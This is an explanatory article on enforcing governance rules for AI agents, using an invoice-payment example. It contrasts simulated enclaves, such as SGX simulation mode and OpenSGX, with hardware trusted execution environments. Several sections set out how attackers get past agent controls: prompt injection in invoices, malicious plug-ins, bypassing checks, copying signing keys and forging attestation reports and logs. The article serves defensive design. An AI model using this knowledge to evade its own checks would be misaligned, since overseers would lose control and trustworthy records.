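# Simulated enclaves and hardware trusted execution environments for enforcing AI governance rules

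## What is a policy enforcement point, and why does its boundary matter?

A policy enforcement point is the component of a computer system that checks every governed action against a rule and allows or blocks it. The idea comes from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. It has become relevant to AI because companies now run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, changing files or moving money, and carries them out through software tools. Rules for these agents include spending limits, mandatory output filters and requirements to log each action.

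An enforcement point is a program running on somebody's machine. Anyone who can alter it, read its secrets or route actions around it can break the rule it enforces, so its strength depends on the boundary between it and the rest of the machine. A *simulated enclave* is software that imitates the interface or behaviour of a protected region without any isolation by the processor. A *hardware trusted execution environment* (hardware TEE) is a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and can attest to. The two may look almost the same to a programmer, but the protection they offer differs when an attacker gains *runtime access*, the ability to read or change a program, its memory or its surroundings while it runs.

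### Writing, deciding and enforcing

Access-control standards divide the work of applying a rule among several components. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point, which makes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point, which enforces them when someone requests a protected resource. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS, adds a component that creates the policy and another that supplies facts about the request, such as the requester's role or account balance. One written policy can then govern many enforcement points, such as those in a mail system and a web server.

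The exchange between the enforcement point and the decision point can be very simple. Under the standard *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), the enforcement point sends a description of who is asking, what action they want to take and on which resource, with optional context such as the time. The decision point returns true or false. False means the action must not go forward, and an error in evaluating the request also counts as false.

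Because of this division, an attacker can defeat enforcement without touching the enforcement point, by rewriting the stored policy, forging the decision on its way back or supplying a false account balance. A boundary around the enforcement point alone doesn't prevent these attacks unless the enforcement point can check where its policy, decisions and facts came from.

Products for AI agents often merge the two roles. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents an open-source policy engine that intercepts each agent action before it runs and usually evaluates the rules in under a tenth of a millisecond. Many deployments are less organized. In proposing a common specification for agent controls, Microsoft describes agent security as scattered across system prompts, framework callbacks, application code, content classifiers and policy engines. A rule that exists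 only in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model) has no enforcement point, so nothing blocks the action if the model disregards the rule.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with orders and proposes payments. A rule forbids any payment above $500 without a manager's approval. The enforcement point holds the payment credential, a secret key that the bank requires on every payment instruction, and the agent has no copy.

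When the agent proposes a payment of $480, the enforcement point checks the amount, signs the instruction with the key and sends it to the bank. When the agent proposes $5,000, the enforcement point signs only if it finds a valid approval for that specific payment. This is an ordinary access control case; the OASIS draft mentions high-value financial transactions that need more than one person's approval.

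The $500 check works only if the agent has no copy of the signing key, because a compromised agent with a copy could call the bank directly. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges a related gap in the company's toolkit, which does not track the keys and tokens an agent holds. An agent could receive an email token for one task and still have it when an attacker takes over during the next. If only the enforcement point holds the key, the bank helps enforce the limit by rejecting any instruction not signed with it. An attacker must then either extract the key or make the enforcement point sign a payment that it should refuse.

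A boundary cannot fix a badly designed rule. Ten payments of $490 to the same supplier all pass a check applied to each payment separately. Microsoft lists the same weakness in its toolkit, which does not recognize when individually permitted actions form a harmful sequence. A limit on the daily total would close this gap, but the enforcement point would then have to store the total, and the boundary would have to protect it as well as the key.

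### Anderson's reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic account of what such a component needs. It was written for a US Air Force panel that wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel's adversary was a legitimate user who writes hostile programs, rather than an outsider trying to get in. An AI agent is in a similar position, since it also has authorised access and may be working for somebody else. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. A reference monitor must meet three requirements.

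1. *It must always be invoked.* If the check lapses for some group of programs, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. Another name for this property is *complete mediation*: no governed action can reach its target without passing the enforcement point.
2. *It must be tamper-proof.* If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing. The companion volume, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts alteration by hand as well as alteration by a program.
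3. *It must be small enough to check.* Analysts have to be able to test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for services such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, which violated the first requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was also not safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

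The same test works on the payment example. Keeping the bank key inside the enforcement point ensures complete mediation for payments that need that key. Comparing an amount with 500 takes a few lines of code, but checking approvals and talking to a bank takes many more. Resistance to tampering has to come from the boundary. Microsoft says its toolkit is application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation. It also warns that if a developer forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action it receives by default, even while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed".

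Anderson stated explicitly that the concept assumes that the system identifies its users reliably, that someone physically protects the machine and its communications, and that the hardware works. These assumptions were modest for an Air Force that owned its computers and guarded the rooms they stood in, but they become a serious problem when the rule is meant to bind the machine's owner.

### Five levels of access

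How good a boundary has to be depends on what the adversary can access. The table lists adversaries from least to most access. A hypervisor, listed in the fourth row, is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer.

| Access level | What the adversary can do | Example | What is at risk in the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Supply text or data only | A prompt injection: instructions hidden in an invoice that the agent reads | The agent's choice of which payments to propose |
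| Process | Run code inside the agent's process | A compromised agent process, for instance after installing a malicious plug-in | Any check or key that shares the agent's memory |
| Administrator | Control the operating system | A rogue administrator | The memory, files and logs of every ordinary program on the system |
| Host | Control the hypervisor or cloud machine | A cloud operator, or a regulated company that runs its own servers | The whole virtual machine, including its operating system |
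| Physical | Touch the hardware | An owner with the server in its own building | The memory chips and the connections between components |

The content level differs in kind from the others because a prompt injection acts on the model and does not change the enforcement program. Even if the injection makes the agent propose a $5,000 payment to a stranger, the payment fails because it has no approval. Microsoft's toolkit does not detect injections that corrupt an agent's reasoning, but it can block the resulting forbidden action. Almost any enforcement point outside the model is therefore a real gain against this adversary, though an injection can still cause a payment that the rule permits.

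The adversary has runtime access at the process level and above. The levels roughly nest, since whoever controls the host can usually take control of an ordinary operating system running on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, lists the parties that a TEE may have to keep out: other applications, the host operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access. In replies to US and British government consultations on AI security, summarised in its *Securing the Agentic Future*, the consortium warned that ordinary cloud security leaves model weights and inference data open to the provider's hypervisor and privileged administrators. The consortium also expects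 agents to hold wallet keys and sign transactions, as in the payment example but with larger sums.

Claims about physical security need care because sources disagree. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset custodian's statement that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The Consortium promises much less. Its threat model covers basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory connections or plugging a hostile device into a port, but generally excludes those that need long or invasive access to the hardware. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, an essay by a practitioner who uses the technology in production, states that physical access defeats memory encryption.

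Which level matters depends on whose rule it is. If the company set the $500 limit for its own benefit, it has no motive to attack its own enforcement point, so the threat is a compromised agent or a dishonest employee. If a regulator imposed the limit, the company itself may want to evade it, and it may control the host and the building. *Enclaves in the Clouds*, by Singh, Cobbe and colleagues, describes how the "Trusted Computing" initiatives of the early 2000s drew criticism for letting vendors control what people could do on their own machines. A regulator who wants a rule to hold on a company's own server is asking for the same power over the machine's owner, though for a different purpose.

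### Enclaves and the terms around them

An *enclave* is a protected region that keeps its code and data apart from other software on the machine. Singh and colleagues use the word interchangeably with TEE and assume hardware backing, so an imitation needs the qualifier "simulated". Industry usage varies enough that the Confidential Computing Consortium issued a separate paper on vocabulary, *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022).

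The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. When the payment enforcement point runs as an ordinary program, that includes the operating system, any hypervisor beneath it and the people who administer both. A hardware TEE is meant to reduce it to the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave, but that code can grow. Singh and colleagues describe developers placing whole language runtimes and operating systems inside enclaves, with a considerable loss of assurance, and point out that an enclave shields faulty code just as it shields sound code.

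A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into an enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when its input changes. If the hash covers the payment rule, changing the 500 in that rule to 50,000 produces a different measurement.

*Attestation* is a signed statement of a measurement, made with a key that traces back to the hardware or platform maker. The *relying party* is the user, auditor or regulator who compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved program and decides whether to accept the statement. In AI governance, "attestation" can also mean assurances about a system's properties, such as an AI model's performance or fairness, which is how RAND uses it. A signed measurement identifies a program but gives no assurance about such properties.

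*Sealing* encrypts an enclave's data so that only the same enclave, or the same device, can recover it later. With sealing, the payment enforcement point can keep the bank key on disk through a restart without revealing it to the administrator. The company can initially deliver the key by *attested key release*, giving it to the program only after checking the program's attestation. The Consortium recommends this arrangement for agents' credentials.

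### What the Consortium's definition excludes

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines "confidential computing" as protecting data in use by running the computation in a hardware-based, attested TEE. Data in use is data that a processor is working on, as opposed to data in storage or in transit. The consortium added "attested" in November 2022; the earlier definition required only that the TEE be hardware-based.

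The Confidential Computing Consortium asks that a TEE provide some level of assurance of three properties, and an enforcement point needs all three. Code integrity means that outsiders cannot change the program to remove the $500 check. Data integrity protects the record of approvals and any running total. Data confidentiality keeps the bank key secret. The Consortium does not include availability and places attacks on it out of scope. Whoever runs the machine can always switch the enclave off. This is tolerable in the payment example because payments stop too, but it is a problem for an output filter if the model can keep answering without it.

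The definition covers TEEs in the cloud, on a company's own servers and on personal devices, and it includes both central and graphics processors. It does not require encryption for isolation, but it excludes any TEE whose root of trust, the component on which all the other guarantees rest, is only software. The Consortium reasons that security is "only as strong as the layers below it". A program that guards its own memory depends on an operating system that can read that memory, and the operating system may in turn depend on a hypervisor.

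Hardware vendors belong to the Consortium and benefit from a definition that requires hardware. But the argument about layers does not depend on their interest, and Anderson made a similar argument against GCOS III. A simulated enclave does not meet the definition, even if it copies the real interface exactly, encrypts its data and issues signed reports.

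## What is a simulated enclave, and what does it reproduce?

Simulated enclaves exist mainly because real ones are awkward to develop for. Many machines lack the necessary processor features, and a real enclave blocks all outside access, including by programmers trying to debug the code inside. A simulated enclave provides the same functions, and often the same measurements and reports, on an ordinary laptop.

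Simulated enclaves differ greatly in how much of a hardware enclave they copy. The simplest is an ordinary program module that a developer has named "enclave", while the most complete is an emulator that executes the processor's enclave instructions one at a time. A more faithful simulation is better for testing but doesn't provide stronger isolation, because every simulation is still ordinary software.

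### Ordinary code under a borrowed name

Suppose the company in the payment example moves its $500 check and its bank key into a separate module, names the module "enclave" and lets the rest of the program call only one function in it. This keeps the code tidy and may prevent accidents. But the module shares the program's memory, so the processor doesn't stop the rest of the program from reading the bank key.

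Some AI governance tools use hardware terms without claiming to have an enclave. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that Microsoft's toolkit includes an "Agent Hypervisor" with execution rings. In a processor, rings are privilege levels that the hardware enforces. The toolkit's core policy engine, however, is a library inside the agents' own process, so the agents and the rules that govern them share one trust boundary.

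Developers use the word "attestation" just as loosely. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a system that lets organizations check one another's AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system compares the agent's model, one designated tool and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. In simulated attacks, these checks stopped every attempt to swap the model or replace the system prompt. Without any defence, none of the model swaps and 27% of the prompt replacements failed.

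That result is useful against someone who tampers with an agent's configuration. But the simulation performs the checks as plain comparisons and hashes within a single process, and it does not measure the program file, the container or the host. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this, and they left out signed reports on purpose, reasoning that a signature adds nothing when no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. Governance does involve such a party, because the evidence comes from a machine that the relying party has reason to distrust.

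### Mock attestation

A closer imitation copies the evidence an enclave produces. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines split off from a customer's cloud server. The Nitro Secure Module gives each enclave an attestation document signed by AWS. The document contains measurements, known as platform configuration registers (PCRs), of items such as the enclave's image file and the certificate of whoever signed that file.

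Code Maven, a catalogue of software for the Rust programming language, lists a development library that mocks this module. Developers can choose the measurements or use random ones, and can sign the resulting documents with their own keys. A relying party's software can read such a document and confirm that the signature matches the developer's certificate, but the certificate chain ends with the developer instead of AWS.

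With a mock like this, the company could test whether its key server releases the bank key for the approved measurement and refuses for any other, which is one half of attested key release. The mock is less useful for testing the program inside the enclave, because the library's development mode only supports reading a register and obtaining an attestation document. Requests to lock a register or get random numbers fail.

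### Intel SGX in simulation mode

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a hardware TEE whose processor instructions let an application set aside part of its own memory as an enclave. Intel's SGX development kit has a simulation mode that runs enclave code on machines without SGX.

The developer chooses the mode when building the program, and the kit then links the program with libraries that imitate the SGX instructions. As Intel describes them, there are two such libraries. The "untrusted" library sits outside the enclave and imitates the instructions that build and dismantle it:

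- ECREATE starts an empty enclave.
- EADD loads pages of code and data into it.
- EEXTEND adds the contents of those pages to the measurement.
- EINIT completes the enclave so that it can run.
- EREMOVE takes pages away again.

The "trusted" library is part of the enclave. It imitates the instructions EEXIT (which leaves the enclave), EGETKEY (which returns a cryptographic key), and EREPORT (which produces a report of the enclave's identity). Simulation mode also replaces SGX's platform software, which provides supporting services such as attestation.

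A program that calls these functions gets plausible answers. In simulation mode, the payment enforcement point would approve $480 and refuse $5,000, as it would on real hardware. But it could not rely on anything the processor provides, including private memory. When a developer asked on Intel's forum whether simulation mode could imitate SGX's memory limits, Intel's support staff answered that the mode treats the enclave and the surrounding program "like a regular application". The operating system can therefore read the enclave's memory and move it to disk, as it can with any other program's memory.

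Simulation mode also lacks some ordinary enclave functions. On real hardware, an enclave can catch certain processor errors and recover from them. In simulation mode, a program can register a handler for these errors, but the enclave never catches them. An enforcement point that depends on this recovery could behave differently when moved to a real enclave.

Sealing still seems to work, but its keys are not secret. On a real SGX processor, the keys that EGETKEY returns descend from a secret unique to that chip. In simulation mode they descend from constants in the development kit's public source code. Intel's *deriv.cpp*, the file that performs the derivation, contains five built-in base keys, including one for sealing and one for reports. The base key for sealing is simply the series of bytes 00, 11, 22 and so on up to ff. The code computes each key as follows:

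key = CMAC(base key, derivation data)

CMAC is a standard method of computing a short authentication code from a key and some data. The derivation data identify the requested key, so different requests produce different keys, as they would on real hardware. But anyone who has the source code and knows the derivation data can compute the same key on any machine. If the payment enforcement point sealed its bank key in simulation mode, it would recover the key after a restart and pass the test, but an administrator could easily decrypt the sealed file.

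The report key has the same weakness. On real hardware, enclaves on the same machine use it to check each other's reports, and they can trust the result because only the processor can supply the key. In simulation mode, ordinary software can compute it.

### Why real attestation fails and a sample program passes

An SGX enclave proves its identity to a remote party with signed evidence that Intel calls a quote. Under the scheme in use in 2021, the relying party sent the quote to the Intel Attestation Service, which checked that it came from a genuine SGX processor. A simulated enclave has no processor key backing it, so it cannot produce a quote that the service would accept.

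Intel's *Unable to run sgx-ra-sample in Simulation Mode* deals with a sample program that contacts the real attestation service. When developers built the sample for simulation, it stopped with an error because it combined a simulated enclave with libraries meant for hardware. Intel's temporary fix loads the simulation libraries instead. The program then runs, but attestation still fails because the enclave lacks SGX's hardware protections.

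Another sample in Intel's kit, RemoteAttestation, prints "Remote attestation success!" in simulation mode. A developer posting as mxl01 had read on Intel's forum that simulation mode does not support remote attestation, and asked there how the sample could succeed. Intel's support staff replied, "Everything is simulated!" The sample contains an emulated attestation service that always returns a success, as Intel explains in a separate support article, and it never contacts the real service.

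The sample includes code for every party in the exchange. One half is the application with its enclave, and the other half stands in for the relying party. The two exchange messages to establish a shared key, and the application sends its quote. The relying party's half then passes the quote to a function that replaces Intel's service. The Apache Software Foundation publishes a modified copy of this code, which calls a real service but retains a comment describing the original behaviour. According to the comment, the simulated function doesn't decrypt or verify the quote. It only produces a verification report and signs part of it with a temporary private key that anyone can read in the source code.

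Whenever the stand-in for the relying party needs a random number, its cryptographic library returns 9. Intel designed it this way so that developers could replay recorded messages and compare the responses with known answers. A success in this sample is evidence that the messages have the right format and arrive in the right order. The sample would also report success on a genuine SGX processor for the same reason, so an auditor who finds a success message in a log needs to know which service checked the quote.

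### OpenSGX and full emulation

Simulation mode replaces a handful of instructions with library functions, while an emulator imitates the processor that executes them. In *OpenSGX*, a 2016 conference paper, Jain, Desai and colleagues presented an emulator for researchers who could not yet get SGX hardware. In December 2015, the team knew of only a few Dell laptops that supported SGX. They built OpenSGX on QEMU, an open-source emulator that translates a program's instructions as it runs, and implemented 21 of the 24 SGX instructions they list. Two of the three missing instructions are for debugging, which a software emulator can do in easier ways.

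OpenSGX has six components:

- The emulated hardware includes the instructions, the protected memory area and the processor's secret key.
- An operating system layer carries out the instructions that only a privileged system may use. Intel's specification had left much of this layer undefined.
- A loader places the program's code and data in enclave memory.
- A user library provides functions for both the enclave and the program around it.
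- Debugger support lets a programmer follow the original instructions, rather than QEMU's translations of them.
- Performance monitoring counts events such as switches into and out of the enclave.

OpenSGX enforces SGX's memory rules on the programs it runs. It intercepts every memory access and raises a fault if, for example, code outside the enclave tries to write to enclave memory. Developers can therefore use it to test whether a program breaks these rules. But the enclave and its surrounding program run as a single process on the real machine, and the checks apply only to code running inside the emulator.

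Jain and colleagues write that OpenSGX "provides no security guarantees". Its trusted computing base includes the emulator, the host operating system and the hardware. The researchers left out memory encryption because it doesn't affect whether a program functions correctly. Users can configure the processor key, which is kept secret on a real chip.

The emulator can still help people design software for a hostile environment. Jain and colleagues wrote their user library to assume that the operating system may give the enclave false information, for instance about newly allocated memory. They also redesigned parts of the anonymity network Tor to keep sensitive data, such as a directory server's signing key, inside an enclave. Such a design can work on real hardware, even though the emulated version provides no protection.

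AWS enclaves have a similar emulator with a confusing name. *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a page in the documentation of the emulator QEMU, describes a machine type called "nitro", which starts a real enclave on an AWS server, and another called "nitro-enclave", which emulates all the devices itself and can run elsewhere. The emulation includes the Nitro Secure Module. According to its author's description, quoted in a 2024 mailing-list reply by Graf, the measurement registers start at zero, and the module reserves some of them and locks them from boot. Only the real enclave can obtain an attestation document signed by AWS. QEMU presents the emulated version as a tool for testing enclave images locally, since real Nitro Enclaves are difficult to debug.

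### Debug mode on real hardware

Simulation is easy to confuse with debug mode, which runs an enclave on real hardware but lets outsiders inspect it. The table compares both with a production enclave on Intel SGX.

| | Simulation | Debug enclave | Production enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an SGX processor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operating system can read enclave memory | Yes | Yes, with special debugging instructions | No |
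| Source of keys | Public constants | The processor, which gives different keys from those in production | The processor |
| Real remote attestation | Fails | Can succeed, with a debug flag in the evidence | Can succeed, without the flag |

*SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) explains that the operating system can read and write a debug enclave's memory using two instructions that do not work on production enclaves. If the payment enforcement point ran in debug mode, an administrator could therefore take the bank key or change the $500 limit, even though the processor and the attestation would be genuine.

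SGX marks debug mode with a single attribute bit in the enclave's report. According to an Intel white paper, the measurement does not include this bit, so a debug enclave and a production enclave can have the same measurement. Weiser and Werner write that the two modes produce different measurements, but Intel designed the mechanism and is the better authority. A relying party that compares only the measurement could accept an enclave whose memory is open to inspection. Intel does keep the two modes' keys separate, so a debug copy cannot open data that the production version sealed.

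AWS made debug mode harder to overlook. According to AWS, when someone starts a Nitro enclave in debug mode or attaches a console to it, the PCR values in its attestation document are all zeros. Any comparison with the expected measurement then fails, so a verifier doesn't need a separate check for debug mode. The mock library for Rust offers random measurements for developers who don't want zeros, so its output can look less like a test than a genuine debug-mode enclave's output does.

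The names of Intel's build settings can also be misleading. A "pre-release" build has the same compiler optimizations as a finished product and runs on real hardware, but it starts the enclave in debug mode. The text of Intel's white paper states this, but a table in the same paper lists pre-release as "non-debug". A later support article confirms that the text is correct. If a developer shipped such a build, the enclave would perform like the finished product, but the operating system could read its memory.

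### What simulation can test and measure

Intel's support staff describe simulation mode as "merely for functional testing". Developers of an enforcement point can use it to check whether the program blocks a payment that lacks a valid approval, keeps a correct daily total after a restart, and fails safely when its policy file is missing. They can run these tests after every code change, on machines without SGX. An emulator also lets researchers try out hardware that doesn't exist. For example, Jain and colleagues suggest adding different memory encryption schemes to OpenSGX and comparing their likely overheads.

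These tests are not evidence of isolation, and simulation mode cannot show how fast the finished system will be. Intel warns that simulated instructions run more slowly than the real ones. Simulation also leaves out some of the overhead of SGX. Kassem mentioned processors with 128 or 256 megabytes set aside for enclaves. A real enclave that outgrows this area has to move encrypted pages in and out, while a simulated one has no such limit. Simulated times can therefore be too long or too short, and no fixed correction can convert them into real ones. Intel recommends measuring a pre-release build on an SGX machine instead. OpenSGX can count enclave instructions and context switches, which may show where a program will be slow, but Jain and colleagues say that it cannot give accurate running times.

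The same caution applies to performance figures for AI governance systems. Nguyen and Husain report that their enforcement adds about 174 microseconds per request. Their simulation runs in one process and its signatures never cross a network, so the figure excludes the time needed to enter an enclave or obtain hardware attestation. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a "hardware-rooted" enforcement point that would run inside a hardware TEE and restrict an AI agent's output as the model generates it. Sharma checked the enforcement logic in a mathematical model with 324 distinct states and found no path that allowed a forbidden action. The design's target of less than a millisecond per check is based on estimates, and Sharma leaves measuring it on AMD's confidential computing hardware to future work.

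## Why can an attacker with runtime access defeat a simulated enclave?

A simulated enclave is ordinary code and data in ordinary memory. An attacker with at least the enclave's privileges can read its keys, change the rule it enforces, or skip its check. The attacker can also forge the evidence the enclave sends to outsiders, because software on the same machine computes that evidence from secrets the attacker can read.

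### The argument from shared privilege

The processor controls which code can access which memory. On an ordinary machine, it keeps each process (a running program) out of the memory of other processes, and the operating system sets those limits. It normally doesn't separate code within a process, so the agent's code, a plug-in and a module named "enclave" running in the same process all have the same access to its memory.

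The argument has four steps:

1. To enforce the $500 limit, the enforcement point needs the limit itself, the code that compares payments with it, and the bank key. While the program runs, all three are in memory.
2. The processor lets code inside a process read and change that process's memory, and it lets the operating system do the same to every process.
3. A simulated enclave adds no restriction that the processor enforces.
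4. Code in the same process, or anyone who controls the operating system, can therefore do anything to the enclave's memory that the enclave can do itself.

The third step is true by definition, so even a full emulator such as OpenSGX doesn't escape the conclusion.

The access an attacker needs depends on where the simulated enclave runs. If it shares the agent's process, access to that process is enough. The attacker generally needs administrator access if the enclave has its own process, and host access if it has its own virtual machine. Moving the enforcement point out of the agent's process therefore makes an attack harder, but this is due to the ordinary separation between processes or machines, not the simulation.

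Process access is a realistic threat for AI agents. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that connects language models to chat services and tools. It found that plug-ins and downloadable skills had become a way to execute code, and that OpenClaw had no dedicated policy mechanism for them. An attacker may therefore not need to break into the system to gain process access, if a user can be persuaded to install a malicious plug-in.

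*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes checking agents' requests on a separate machine, argues that three research defences, CaMeL, Progent and IsolateGPT, enforce their policies within the trust domain that an attacker influences through the model. That influence gives the attacker only content access, which a deterministic check can withstand even when it runs inside the agent's process. But many agents can write and run programs. If an injected instruction gets such an agent to run hostile code in its own process, the attacker gains process access.

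### Four ways to break the $500 limit

Suppose the company puts a simulated enclave inside the agent's process. The enclave stores the $500 limit, decides whether to approve each payment, signs the approved ones with the bank key and writes a log. An attacker wants to send $5,000 to a stranger without a manager's approval.

| Asset | With process access | With administrator access |
|---|---|---|
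| Rule | Change the limit in memory, until the next restart | Also change the stored policy, so that the new limit survives a restart |
| Decision | Skip the check, or turn a refusal into an approval | The same, from outside the process |
| Credential | Copy the bank key, or use the signing function without permission | Also copy the key from any file the program can decrypt without outside help |
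| Log | Leave out or falsify new entries, and alter old ones in any file the process can write to | Replace or delete any log stored on the machine |

An attacker who compromises any one of the first three assets can move the money, because the bank receives a valid signature in each case and has no reason to refuse.

If an attacker changes the stored policy, an auditor can compare the altered file with the approved version. Tampering only with the decision leaves the rule intact, so an auditor who inspects the policy afterwards still finds a limit of $500. Copying the credential does the most lasting damage, because the attacker can then sign payments from another computer. Reinstalling the enforcement point doesn't stop this, so the company has to get the bank to cancel the key.

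An attacker with runtime access can bypass the $500 limit even if the policy is signed. If the manager signs the policy with a key kept elsewhere, the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for a higher limit. But the code that verifies the signature is in the same memory as the code that checks the payment, so the attacker can skip both.

### Why a remote party cannot tell honest evidence from forged evidence

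A regulator who cannot inspect the company's machine might ask the simulated enclave to prove that the approved program is running. The regulator sends a fresh random number, so that the company can't reuse an old answer. The enclave replies with a report of this form:

report = (m, n, MAC(K, m ‖ n))

Here m is the measurement of the program, n is the regulator's random number, and ‖ joins the two. MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the secret key K can compute.

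An attacker who can read the key K can remove the payment limit, write the approved measurement into a report and compute the report's authentication code. The forged report is bit-for-bit identical to the honest one, so any test the regulator applies to the report must give the same result for both. Some signature schemes add randomness, so two honest reports may differ. Forged reports then vary in the same way, and the regulator accepts them as often as honest ones.

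A longer key or a stronger algorithm doesn't help, since these only stop people who don't have K. The random number shows that the report is recent, but not which program computed it.

Hiding K would not be enough either. The software that measures the program has to read it from memory that the attacker controls. An attacker could leave the reporting code untouched and have it report on a clean copy, or change the program after the measurement. Reliable evidence requires a key that the attacker can't reach and a trustworthy component to take the measurement, both of which hardware TEEs are designed to provide.

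*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system with this kind of simulated boundary. One of its requirements is execution isolation, which is meant to limit the effect of a compromised agent. The paper lists this requirement as simulated, with a stand-in inside the process, an attestation report based on HMAC (a common type of MAC) and "no isolation boundary". The key that verifies such a report can also create one, so if the company and the regulator both hold the key, a court cannot tell from the report which of them made it.

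With Intel's SGX simulation mode, forgery doesn't even require runtime access, because the report keys come from public constants.

The problem also hurts honest companies. Even if a company faithfully runs the approved program in a simulated enclave, a cheating competitor could produce the same evidence, so a careful regulator should give the honest company no credit for its report.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

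Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, is a prominent example of enforcement inside the agent's own process. Microsoft designed it to attach to the extension points of existing agent frameworks, such as LangChain's callback handlers, so that developers wouldn't have to rewrite their agents. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) explains that, in Microsoft's own agent framework, the toolkit adds its policy checks, rogue-behaviour detection and audit log "in the same process", with no separate program for requests to pass through. This design helps keep the checks fast, but it also means that an attacker with access to that process can defeat them.

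The toolkit's "execution rings" do not stop an attacker with runtime access. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) explains that each agent has a trust score, with a maximum of 1,000 according to Microsoft. By default, an agent with a score of at least 900 belongs to Ring 0 and can modify policies, while one below 400 belongs to Ring 3 and is limited to reading and sandboxed execution. mosiddi compares a blocked action to an ordinary program trying to access the operating system's memory. The processor blocks that program, whereas the toolkit relies on software that compares a score with a threshold. An attacker who can write to the memory holding either number can change the result.

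Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists tampering with policies and audit logs as a risk, and includes signed attestations and hash-chained logs among its defences. Its main residual risks include overly permissive policies, human approvers who decide badly under time pressure, and tools that behave unsafely within their permitted scope. They do not include a compromised host process, which would undermine all of these defences together.

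The toolkit's developers say that every control fails if someone compromises the runtime, because the attacker can then bypass the policies, take the credentials and forge the logs. They propose enforcement backed by hardware TEEs to address this.

Developers can also run the toolkit outside the agent's process. mosiddi describes placing it in a separate container next to the agent, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a summary of the project, says that the project's documentation recommends separate containers for operating-system-level isolation. An attacker then needs more access, provided that the agent cannot reach its tools by another route.

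The toolkit is useful against attackers with only content access, even when it runs inside the process. In a test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, Microsoft found a violation rate of 26.67% when developers only instructed the model to follow the rules. Microsoft concluded that instruction-following alone should not count as a security boundary. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* reports a rate of 0.00% in the project's benchmarks with the policy engine in place.

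Even this protection depends on complete mediation. Microsoft's threat model warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape a rule that identifies tools by name. It recommends blocking every tool the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

### What enclawed's perfect score measured

Another software control, enclawed, has a perfect test score and a name that suggests an enclave. Metere (2026) presents it as a hardened version of OpenClaw for regulated industries. It adds signed plug-ins, restrictions on network connections, a scanner for sensitive data and a tamper-evident log. The name of its strict mode, "enclaved", refers to stricter settings, not isolation by the processor. Metere leaves hardware and operating-system access controls to the organization that deploys the software.

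The score comes from a second paper, *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026), which compared enclawed with the original OpenClaw on 1,600 samples, half of them adversarial. The samples covered four kinds of failure on the chat services Discord and Telegram. OpenClaw caught none of the adversarial samples. The open-source version of enclawed caught all 800 and raised no false alarms on the 800 legitimate ones.

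The four categories have names that could describe runtime attacks, but the test samples were much milder:

| Category | What the name refers to | What the test used |
|---|---|---|
| Gate bypass | An action that avoids the check and leaves no matching log entry | A chat message with typical prompt-injection phrases |
| Audit forgery | A log entry for an action that never happened | A false entry, written by the test program, with no matching action |
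| Silent failure | An action that partly takes effect after approval, while the log records a failure | A chat message containing something shaped like a secret key |
| Wrong target | An action that affects a different target from the approved one | A chat message containing an email address and a phone number |

In three of the four categories, the test measured whether enclawed recognised suspicious text. The audit-forgery test examined behaviour instead, by comparing the actions in the log with a list of actual changes. This is a sound way to detect a false entry as long as both lists and the comparison program are trustworthy.

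In Metere's threat model, the adversary controls any text the system processes and knows all the source code, but cannot compromise the host process, the keys that verify plug-ins, the file system that holds the log, or the cryptography. Metere assigns those threats to other controls, such as process isolation and storage that nobody can overwrite.

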